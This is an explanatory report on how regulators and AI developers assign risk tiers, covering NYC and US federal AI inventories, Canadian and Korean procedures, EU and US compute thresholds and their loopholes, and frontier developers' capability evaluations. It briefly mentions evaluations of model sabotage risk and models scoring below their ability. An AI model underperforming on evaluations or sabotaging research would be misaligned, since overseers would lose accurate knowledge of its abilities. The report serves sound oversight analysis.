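The New York State Comptroller reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law for the period from July 2023 to June 2025. The December 2025 audit called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

*NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's summary of the Comptroller's audit, gives the main figures. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked the posted audits of 32 companies and flagged one compliance issue. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems the department had missed. They also made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, which routed only three correctly. The department had received two complaints in two years.

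These figures show that the city missed problems in documents it had, but not how many employers had wrongly decided that the law did not apply to them. According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI.

The city accepted most of the recommendations, which include staff training, better complaint routing and more proactive reviews. These should improve the handling of known cases. But applicants rarely complain about a tool they don't know about, and a review of posted audits reaches only employers that already accept that the law applies to them. The city could close this gap by requiring every employer that uses hiring software to publish either an audit or a statement of why it needs none, similar to the EU's requirement that providers register if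 they claim the exemption filter. An employer that published neither would then clearly be in breach.

State auditors criticised New York City for relying on agencies to report their own AI tools and for making some risk assessments voluntary, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### How US federal agencies sort their own AI

Federal agencies must record the kind of opt-out that New York employers do not have to disclose. The rules are in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision.

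The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, including medical devices and biometric identification. An official who thinks such a use does not meet the definition must explain this in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and OMB can ask to see the explanation. The agency must also publish a summary where the law allows.

High-impact uses need testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and, where appropriate, a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place or stop using the system. A lower tier saves agencies work and avoids the risk of having to switch off a tool they depend on, though it brings them no profit because they don't sell their systems.

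The 2025 inventories list 3,611 AI uses at 41 agencies, excluding the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Agencies labelled 445 of them, or 12.3 percent, high-impact. They determined that another 110 were not high-impact despite being presumed so, roughly one for every four that received the label. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which AI Analytics built from OMB's data, shows how much agencies differ.

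| Agency | Reported uses | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | 0.2% |

Some of this variation reflects differences in the agencies' work. NASA told FedScoop that most of its systems are in research and that only three had seemed potentially high-impact (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). The health department's figure is harder to explain, because the definition of high-impact expressly includes effects on human health and safety.

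### A description that lost a word

FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact’* reports that none of the four health department uses that carried the stricter labels in 2024 has the high-impact label in the 2025 inventory.

One was a system from the software company Palantir that helps the refugee office read notices about children separated from their parents. The department classed it as "safety-impacting" in 2024, but in 2025 declared it not high-impact because it was "narrowly focused on extracting key data points from scanned notices". The CV firm would describe its table tool in much the same way.

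Another 2024 entry described a tool for "triaging" reports about the safety of children released from the office's care. It would extract data from the reports and recommend which to handle first. The closest 2025 entry uses "structuring" instead of "triaging" in its title and does not mention priorities.

The department may have dropped the ranking feature, in which case the lower label could be right. It may have kept the feature and changed only the description, or the entries may describe different tools. The inventory doesn't show which explanation is correct, and the department did not answer FedScoop's questions. An auditor could find out by checking whether the tool still recommends an order.

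The same department plans to use generative AI for a "first cut at scoring" scholarship essays. It did not list this use even as presumed high-impact, although the definition covers access to education. Even if a human makes the final decision, the first score could determine which essays get a close reading.

### Homeland Security and "a principal basis"

According to FedScoop, in January 2026 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed 51 active AI uses as high-impact and another 46 that were presumed high-impact but that DHS determined were not. One of the 46 was ELITE, a Palantir tool for immigration officers. It extracts addresses from records such as warrants, and officers review the resulting leads before deciding what to do.

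*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) argues that DHS wrongly treats human review as a reason to avoid the high-impact label. The memorandum partly supports this argument, because human oversight alone does not rule out that label. But under the memorandum, AI can also be part of a decision without being a principal basis for it. DHS could argue that an officer acts on the warrant and uses ELITE only to find the address. Whether that is accurate depends on how often officers reject a lead and what else they consult, which the inventory entry does not report.

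Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process. Her test would make it harder to choose a convenient answer, but it would also cover many minor tools.

DHS classed at least one controversial tool as high-impact: Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app for immigration agents, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). But the label led to little public evidence about the app. When asked about monitoring for harm to civil rights, the department said it had established "sufficient monitoring protocols" but gave no results.

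### Which way the labels moved

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) matched more than 1,000 AI uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those with a stricter label in 2024, 175 kept one and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Only eight uses moved to a stricter label. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency explained that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

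About 15 percent of the stricter-labelled uses therefore moved down, while at most about 1 percent of the others moved up. Strategic classification could produce this imbalance, but the rules also changed between the two inventories. Brookings describes the old test as whether AI would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, which is broader than the new test. FedScoop considers the two definitions similar because both refer to a principal basis. The 2024 rules used both phrases, with "principal basis" in the definition and "control or significantly influence" in the list of presumed uses. If the new rules are narrower in practice, honest officials would also have moved more uses down than up.

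Some agencies removed high-impact labels around the April 2026 deadline. They may have wanted to avoid the new requirements, or the deadline may have prompted their first careful review. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that agencies' reading of "a principal basis" could be faithful or opportunistic. He noted that the public justification is only two sentences long. Dated drafts and the written explanations sent to chief AI officers would be better evidence of motive.

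Agencies can also accept the stricter label without showing that they followed the required safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses lacked some required information about risk management. OMB does not require this information for high-impact uses that are not deployed. The missing entries don't prove that agencies skipped the safeguards, but an agency that can leave entries blank has less reason to resist the stricter label.

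An agency can also keep the label but avoid some duties through a waiver. The memorandum lets a chief AI officer waive particular safeguards after a written risk assessment, and the officer must report the waiver to OMB. The updated DHS directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on certain uses, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

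### What federal auditors checked

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has mostly found missing information. Its early government-wide review found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 of 20 agencies, and two agencies had listed systems that were not AI. In February 2026, GAO found that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information, but this did not establish whether the systems worked well or what effects they had.

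GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) looks more closely at the IRS, whose June 2025 internal inventory listed 126 active AI uses. GAO found quality problems in 62 entries, and more than a quarter of the uses had no stated benefit.

The inventory also left out several tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases. Officials responsible for missing entries knew about the agency's AI rules but did not know the rules applied to contracted tools. In an earlier case, officials did not know that the company verifying taxpayers' identities for them was using AI. These are some of the clearest signs of honest error in the federal record. But criminal investigators also said they might have left tools out to avoid revealing sensitive information.

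GAO also found a single entry for a tool that first selected tax returns for research audits and later helped two other units choose taxpayers for enforcement audits. IRS officials thought one entry was enough because the goal was similar. GAO wanted separate entries so the agency could judge the risk of each use, including whether it was high-impact. Otherwise, a classification made for research could carry over to enforcement without anyone reconsidering it.

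The IRS reviewed the quality of its entries in 2024 but suspended these reviews in early 2025 after staff cuts. In February 2026 it brought back a team of tax, data and legal specialists to review high-impact uses. Such a team checks whether the safeguards are in place, but it will not see a use that its owner wrongly placed in the lower tier.

An inspector general's audit found that DHS had withheld 66 AI uses from the public without formal justification, according to EconoTimes. Counts of labels in the public inventories therefore miss some of the systems whose labels may matter most.

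### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have less freedom to choose a tier directly, because a formula assigns it. A Treasury Board directive requires them to complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they deploy a system that makes or helps make administrative decisions. The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, such as whether the department has consulted experts or documented how it checks its data.

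The tool totals the points from the risk answers and converts them into a percentage of the maximum. If the mitigation answers score at least 80 percent of their own maximum, the tool cuts the risk score by 15 percent. A final score of up to 25 percent is Level I, up to 50 is Level II, up to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV. At Levels III and IV, a human must make the final decision.

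A system with a risk score of 58 percent would normally be at Level III, which requires a human decision. A mitigation score of 80 percent reduces its risk score to 49.3 percent (58 × 0.85), which puts it at Level II, where it may decide without a human. With a mitigation score of 79 percent, it gets no reduction and stays at Level III. One more "yes" about a documented process can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. The reduction rewards real precautions, but it also creates a sharp cutoff, and the department's own answers determine which side a system falls on.

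Departments must publish the final results, including their answers, on the government's open data site. An outsider can then recalculate the score and compare individual answers with what the department says elsewhere about the system. Published answers are much easier to check than a two-sentence explanation of why AI is not a principal basis for a decision. But the questionnaire is freely available online, so officials can try different answers before publishing.

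Publication also can't show how consistently departments answer. To measure that, the Treasury Board could give the same project file to several teams and compare the levels they assign. It could then compare their answers with those of the department that wants to launch the system, which would help distinguish disagreements caused by confusing questions from answers that suit the department.

The directive's scoring formula can only help if a department first recognises that the directive applies and completes an assessment. *The Globe and Mail* reported in 2021 that Canada's defence department had used AI hiring services without completing one.

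### South Korea's confirmation procedure

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, an operator unsure whether its AI is "high-impact" can ask the science ministry. The high-impact tier covers systems with a significant effect on life, safety or basic rights in areas such as healthcare, hiring and lending. Under the implementing decree, the ministry has 30 days to answer and can extend that once by another 30.

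For an honest operator, asking the ministry can be better than relying on a private checker or a lawyer's opinion, because the ministry enforces the Act. The CV firm could ask about the column for "years of relevant experience" before building it. But the ministry's answer would depend on the firm's description, so it would offer little assurance if the firm left out that recruiters sort applicants by that column.

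The procedure is voluntary, which limits what can be learned from requests in its first year. The government promised to hold off on fines for at least a year, so operators that asked in 2026 had little immediate penalty to fear. Even after that, the maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. An operator that hopes to avoid the high-impact duties also has a reason not to ask, because an adverse answer would make it hard to claim later that the rule was unclear.

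The number of requests therefore mostly measures how many operators are unsure and willing to ask. To look for under-classification, the ministry would also have to examine similar products whose makers never asked. For example, if it confirmed that one hiring tool was high-impact, it could check how the makers of competing tools had classified theirs.

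## Staying below a compute threshold

The tier of a hiring tool depends on words such as "narrow" and "preparatory". For the largest general-purpose models, the EU and three US states instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations performed to train the model. A number leaves less room for argument than "preparatory" does, but someone still has to decide which operations to include, and developers calculate their own totals.

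### Why lawmakers count operations

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers train them with more compute. These regularities, called scaling laws, make compute a rough guide to what a model can do, and so to the harm it could cause.

Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, from the chips they have to reserve, whereas a model can't be tested until it exists. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add that compute combines a model's size and its training data in one figure that providers can work out fairly easily. The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect measure of capability and may replace it.

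### The EU's presumption

The AI Act puts general-purpose models in its systemic-risk tier if they have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider of a model in this tier must evaluate it, assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

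A provider should estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. It has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after learning that the model will cross it. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains how it calculated the figure.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must prove this, and the natural evidence is actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The provider cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a risky model with good safeguards still belongs in the tier. The tier's duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the provider must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

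Under *Article 52*, the European Commission may also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, based on criteria that include compute, benchmark results and number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to give the required notice, and may fine that provider.

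A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP is not presumed to belong in the systemic-risk tier, but it still belongs there if it matches the most advanced models. On the Commission's current reading, however, only the compute thresholds trigger the duty to notify. The provider of a very capable smaller model would therefore have to recognise the model's status itself, and the Commission would not be expecting a notification.

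### The line in three US states

California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and New York uses the same figure. New York's governor signed an overhaul of the RAISE Act in March 2026 that closely tracks the Californian law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). KPMG says it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with its own law in July 2026. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the definitions in all three laws as nearly identical, though Illinois also requires independent audits of large developers. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Illinois, like California, applies a revenue test of $500 million.

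A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is thus above the European threshold and below the American ones. California's threshold is part of its definition of a frontier model, so the law does not cover a developer just below it, and officials have no power to designate that developer's model as a frontier model. A developer therefore gains more by staying below California's threshold than by staying below the European one, which only creates a presumption.

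### A model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a company plans a language model with 100 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The guidelines give a common rule of thumb:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 10 percent below the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

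The company could instead calculate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second and running at 50 percent of that speed, would need 21 days to train this model. If the true share was 56 percent, the same 21 days come to just over 10^25 FLOP. An authority that knew only the number of chips and the dates could not tell whether the model was above the threshold.

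The European Commission accepts an estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30 percent, if the provider documents its assumptions. A company that reports 9.0 × 10^24 could therefore have used anything from 6.3 to 11.7 × 10^24. The margin doesn't raise the threshold, so only an estimate below about 7.7 × 10^24 would keep the model under it even if the true figure were 30 percent higher.

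### What the company has to count

The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes the main training run and later stages such as fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on selected material.

The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text a model has written for training, also counts unless the data is publicly accessible. The provider must include the compute used to generate text it later discarded. Generating text takes only the prediction step, roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Suppose the company has a model of the same size generate 3 trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth as part of its 15 trillion training tokens, and later trains the finished model on another trillion.

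| Stage | Compute (FLOP) | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 9.0 × 10^24 | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Writing 3 trillion tokens of private synthetic data | 0.6 × 10^24 | 9.6 × 10^24 |
| Later training on 1 trillion tokens | 0.6 × 10^24 | 10.2 × 10^24 |

The model is now over the threshold, and because the company planned all of this, it should have notified the Commission before the main run. If it had counted only the compute used to generate the synthetic text it kept, the total would have been about 9.7 × 10^24, still under the threshold. An engineer who has never read the guidelines could easily make that mistake.

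Providers may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, the training of auxiliary models that score answers, and the training of any larger model that the counted model learns from. The exclusion for public synthetic data also offers a lawful way to get back under the threshold. If the company published its 3 trillion tokens, the total would apparently fall to 9.6 × 10^24. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because providers may be unable to tell it from other public text, but that reason hardly applies to a company's own output. Publishing is less appealing because it would also give the data to competitors.

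Renaming a model doesn't reset its compute count, because the Commission treats everything the provider develops from one main training run as the same model. It is less clear what happens when a company uses one run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP to make two specialised versions, each with 0.6 × 10^24 FLOP of extra training. Each version's total is 9.6 × 10^24, but the shared run and both rounds of extra training add up to 10.2 × 10^24.

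### When another company continues the training

Suppose instead that the company releases its model at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and an unrelated firm trains it further with 2 × 10^24. Training now totals 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, but possibly neither company has to notify anyone. The guidelines normally treat a firm that modifies a model as a new provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, here 3 × 10^24. If the first company had done the extra training itself, its model would have exceeded the threshold.

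The one-third test is only an indicator, so the Commission could still hold the second firm responsible if its change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or risk. Training that a contractor does on the original provider's behalf also counts as the provider's own.

A firm that cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model has to use a much stricter limit. For a model outside the systemic-risk tier, this limit is a third of 10^23 FLOP, about one-ninetieth of the limit in the example. The second firm therefore gains nothing by not asking how the first one trained its model.

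### Four gaps and their proposed remedies

Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, looked for techniques that raise a model's capabilities without raising its counted compute. The paper predates the Commission's guidelines, and one of the two regimes it examined, a US executive order with a 10^26 reporting threshold, has since been revoked. The last column below compares the paper's remedies with the Commission's current counting rules.

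| Technique | Remedy of Pistillo and Villalobos | Position in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training | The provider counts all of it |
| Reusing a trained model as a teacher | Regulate the new model if its teacher is over the line, or lower the line tenfold | The teacher's own training doesn't count |
| Expanding a trained model | Lower the line to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious | Earlier training counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
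| Spending more compute on each request | Convert the excess into training compute and add it | Doesn't count |

Pistillo and Villalobos derive the 15 percent floor from a scaling law. They calculate that 14.4 percent more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2 percent, about the smallest change researchers can reliably detect. The floor would spare the many people who make small adjustments to existing models. It would also ignore the later training in the example, which uses less than 7 percent of the main run's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved some results with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute, so the floor could miss important changes.

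Reusing a model usually means distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". One proposal would lower the EU threshold to 10^24 FLOP for models that reuse others, based on an estimate that reuse can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. This treats the best case as typical. In one set of distillation experiments presented with the proposal, the reduction was 60 percent, so a student matching a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need about 4 × 10^24.

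Regulating a student model according to its teacher's compute avoids having to estimate how much compute distillation saved. New York came close to this approach in an earlier definition of "frontier model" in the RAISE Act, which referred to distillation as well as very large-scale training, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The EU rules count part of the compute used in distillation, because text that a teacher generates privately for the student counts as synthetic data. In the example, generating the 3 trillion tokens with a teacher ten times the student's size would have added 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

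A company could also train a teacher model above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student model. The Act's definition excludes models used for research before they reach the market, and Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, calls this a structural gap. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope. The guidelines partly support this warning, since they treat a model as on the market if internal processes essential to a product depend on it. Whether training a student model counts as such a process is unresolved.

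Expansion means adding untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing to train it. In published experiments, this reduced training compute by 20 to 76 percent. A model that would otherwise take 10^25 FLOP would take 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP with the largest reduction and 8 × 10^24 with the smallest. A single lower threshold for all expanded models would therefore be far too strict for some of them.

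### Compute at the time of use

A developer can also improve answers after training by letting the model reason for longer, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, this method can replace an even larger increase, but it requires far more compute per request.

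Take a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that would normally use 10^11 operations for a request. If its developer raises this to 10^14, their remedy treats the model as if its training had taken 10^26, well over the EU line. (Their own example uses 10^15, which is a ten-thousandfold increase and not the thousandfold one they describe.)

The weak point is the conversion rate between training compute and reasoning compute, which varies by task and has been estimated on older models. Customers can also choose how long a model reasons, so the same model could be below the threshold for a quick question and above it for a hard one. A law would have to specify a setting, perhaps the highest that the provider offers. Until then, cost gives developers some reason not to replace training with reasoning, because they pay for extra training once but for extra reasoning on every request.

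*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) proposes supervising use directly instead of converting it into training compute. It sorts 20 possible mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. Cloud companies, for example, could identify heavy users and keep records of their activity. These records would give an authority a second source of information that the model's provider does not control, much as customers' invoices help Spanish tax auditors.

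Ansari rated the readiness of the technology, which does not show that any mechanism would work as regulation. A second rater checked seven of the 20 ratings and agreed exactly on five. None of the mechanisms was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings cover models served by large commercial providers, not those that people run on their own machines. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy, unlike counting training operations.

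### Efficiency or avoidance

Sandra Wachter warns that a compute threshold rewards providers for getting below it even if their models are no less dangerous. But a model can fall below the threshold simply because its developer found a way to train it with less compute.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, seems to have stayed below the EU threshold through real efficiency. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25, but the Commission offers the formula only for models that use every parameter for each token. US export controls restricted DeepSeek's supply of chips, so it had good reason to use less compute regardless of European law.

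A company avoiding the threshold would tend to make choices that make little sense otherwise. It might stop a run at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP while the model was still improving quickly, or hand the last stage of training to a nominally independent firm. An investigator could compare the final run with the budget the engineers first requested, and check whether the company uses the same technique on models far from the threshold.

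A provider's motive for staying below the threshold should affect the penalty more than the tier, since models with the same capabilities pose the same risk whether the provider sought efficiency or wanted to avoid regulation. Designation suits this problem because the Commission can assess capabilities directly. The Commission can also change the threshold, but that is harder to get right. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, because a given capability now takes fewer operations. But the Act's standard is relative to the most advanced models, and as those improve, a model that just crosses 10^25 operations may be far behind them, which is a reason to raise the threshold. Until the threshold changes, the provider of such a model can argue in a rebuttal that its model is far behind the most advanced ones, instead of designing its training to stay below the threshold.

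### No known dispute over a count

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. Huxiu says that there were more than 30 recipients and that the Commission has not published the full list.

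The additional questions suggest that the AI Office already treats some providers as belonging to the higher tier, but they don't show whether those providers notified the Office or the Office reached that conclusion itself. No rebuttal, designation or dispute over a compute count is publicly known, and the details of any notification are not public. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models, subject to trade secret protection, but it does not appear to have done so yet.

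A list would help outsiders find models that should be on it but aren't. They could start with openly released models, whose parameters anyone can count. They would usually have to rely on the developer for the number of training tokens. That number may be less well documented, because the Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from keeping technical documentation of their training unless the model is in the systemic-risk tier.

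## Developers testing their own models against capability thresholds

Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. A capability threshold is meant to be based on the ability itself, so a model enters a higher tier if, for example, it could help an amateur make a nerve agent. Companies that build the most advanced models have written such thresholds into their own safety policies, often called frontier safety frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds (Raman, Madkour et al., *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

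These developers have more control than the CV firm from the earlier sections. The firm applies a rule that legislators wrote, whereas a developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests, runs them and decides what the results mean.

### How a threshold works

*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, is a typical example. It sets a threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic tests its models for signs of this ability, for instance by asking them to troubleshoot laboratory procedures. Company specialists weigh the results and draft a risk assessment, and the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. For models over the threshold, Anthropic promises safeguards including filters against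 dangerous answers, limits on who may bypass those filters, and stronger security against model theft.

Capability is an imperfect proxy for risk, Raman and colleagues point out, because harm also depends on who uses the model and whether its safeguards work. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company had put its models in the right tier, but those exchanges lacked part of the protection.

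### Choices that change the result

A developer first chooses the tests. Anthropic's 2023 policy relied on tests specified in advance. In October 2024 the company replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model is far enough from the threshold. It made the change because fixed tests can miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and because its best tests changed often. Those are good reasons, but outsiders can no longer hold the company to a test it named before seeing the results.

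Tests can also become too easy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June 2026 but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks (METR, 2026). Anthropic had the same problem with its best task-based tests of AI research ability, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the company's latest risk assessment. Once a model passes nearly every test, the tests can no longer show that it is below the threshold, and the decision depends on other evidence.

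The developer also decides how much elicitation to do, meaning how hard its testers try to bring out the model's best performance. Suppose a test has 50 hacking tasks, and the developer treats a model that solves at least 25 as over the threshold. With one attempt at each task, the model solves 20, or 40 percent. An attacker would try more than once. If testers also allow three attempts and count a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the expected share rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, assuming that attempts are independent and all tasks are equally hard. The same model would then solve about 39 tasks, which is well over the threshold.

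In a 2024 review of its own compliance, Anthropic reported that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk low that it had substantially underestimated its models' abilities. Anthropic's policy had once suggested using 1 percent of compute for elicitation, but the company replaced that figure with a general requirement to match the effort expected of adversaries. Models can score below their ability for reasons other than weak elicitation, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks an ability.

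Developers also choose which version of a model to test. A version trained to refuse dangerous requests may score low on a weapons test because it refuses to answer, but someone who stole the model could remove that training. An early version may be weaker than the one released, and the developer may never release its strongest version. Anthropic's risk reports cover an unreleased model only if the company determines that it could pose significantly greater risks than models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this includes any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

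### What a developer does with doubt

In the hacking example, the developer still has to decide what a score of 20 out of 50 means. With so few tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 40 percent score runs from roughly 26 to 54 percent, which includes the 50 percent threshold. The developer could accurately say that the model did not reach the threshold, which leads to the lower tier, or that the model might still be over it, which under a cautious policy leads to the higher tier. Raman and colleagues recommend setting thresholds with a safety margin for this reason. A developer could, for example, apply the safeguards once a model solves 15 tasks.

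Developers unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold have sometimes treated it as if it had, and sometimes not. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In February 2026, it also had difficulty ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. The company wrote that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like", but it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, similar to one that crossing the threshold would have required.

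METR (2026) reviewed the research-automation section of Anthropic's February risk report and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. One problem was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". A single missing answer is weak evidence of bias, but it can affect the result of a small survey.

The burden of safeguards may explain part of the difference. Calling a model dangerous places little burden on a developer when the filters already exist and block few paying customers, but more when the safeguards would slow the company's own research or don't exist yet. Caution about weapons therefore doesn't show that a developer will be equally cautious about every threshold.

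### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Anthropic's hardest threshold to apply concerns AI that speeds up AI development. If each model helps build a better successor, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than safeguards. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically and AI is probably the cause.

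Anthropic counts acceleration as dramatic if it "observe[s] or expect[s]" progress at twice both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

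Anthropic has rewritten this threshold repeatedly:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Splits it into fully automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress |
| February 2026 | Rewrites the policy; progress must now compress two years of 2018–2024 advances into one |
| April 2026 | Clarifies that doubling researchers' productivity is not enough |
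| July 2026 | Excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI |

The July change took effect on the 8th, one week before the cut-off date for Anthropic's August risk report. It makes the threshold harder to meet in one situation, when AI's contribution offsets a slowdown from other causes. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect self-reinforcing acceleration, and that steady progress might not speed up. The explanation is coherent, and there is no public evidence that the change affected the report's conclusion. But the chief executive and the scaling officer, who decide whether the risk assessment is adequate, also propose changes to the policy, subject to board approval.

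### Just below two

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. The private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

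METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In the ninefold example, that would mean a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold. The public statement was literally true, but a reader would not have guessed how close the figure was to the threshold. METR thought that the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

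METR published a broader study on the same day, based on about 11 weeks of access to internal data and on interviews with staff. Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The evaluators subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speed-up. Their comparison covered tasks with gradable results, so a factor of two does not by itself meet Anthropic's definition.

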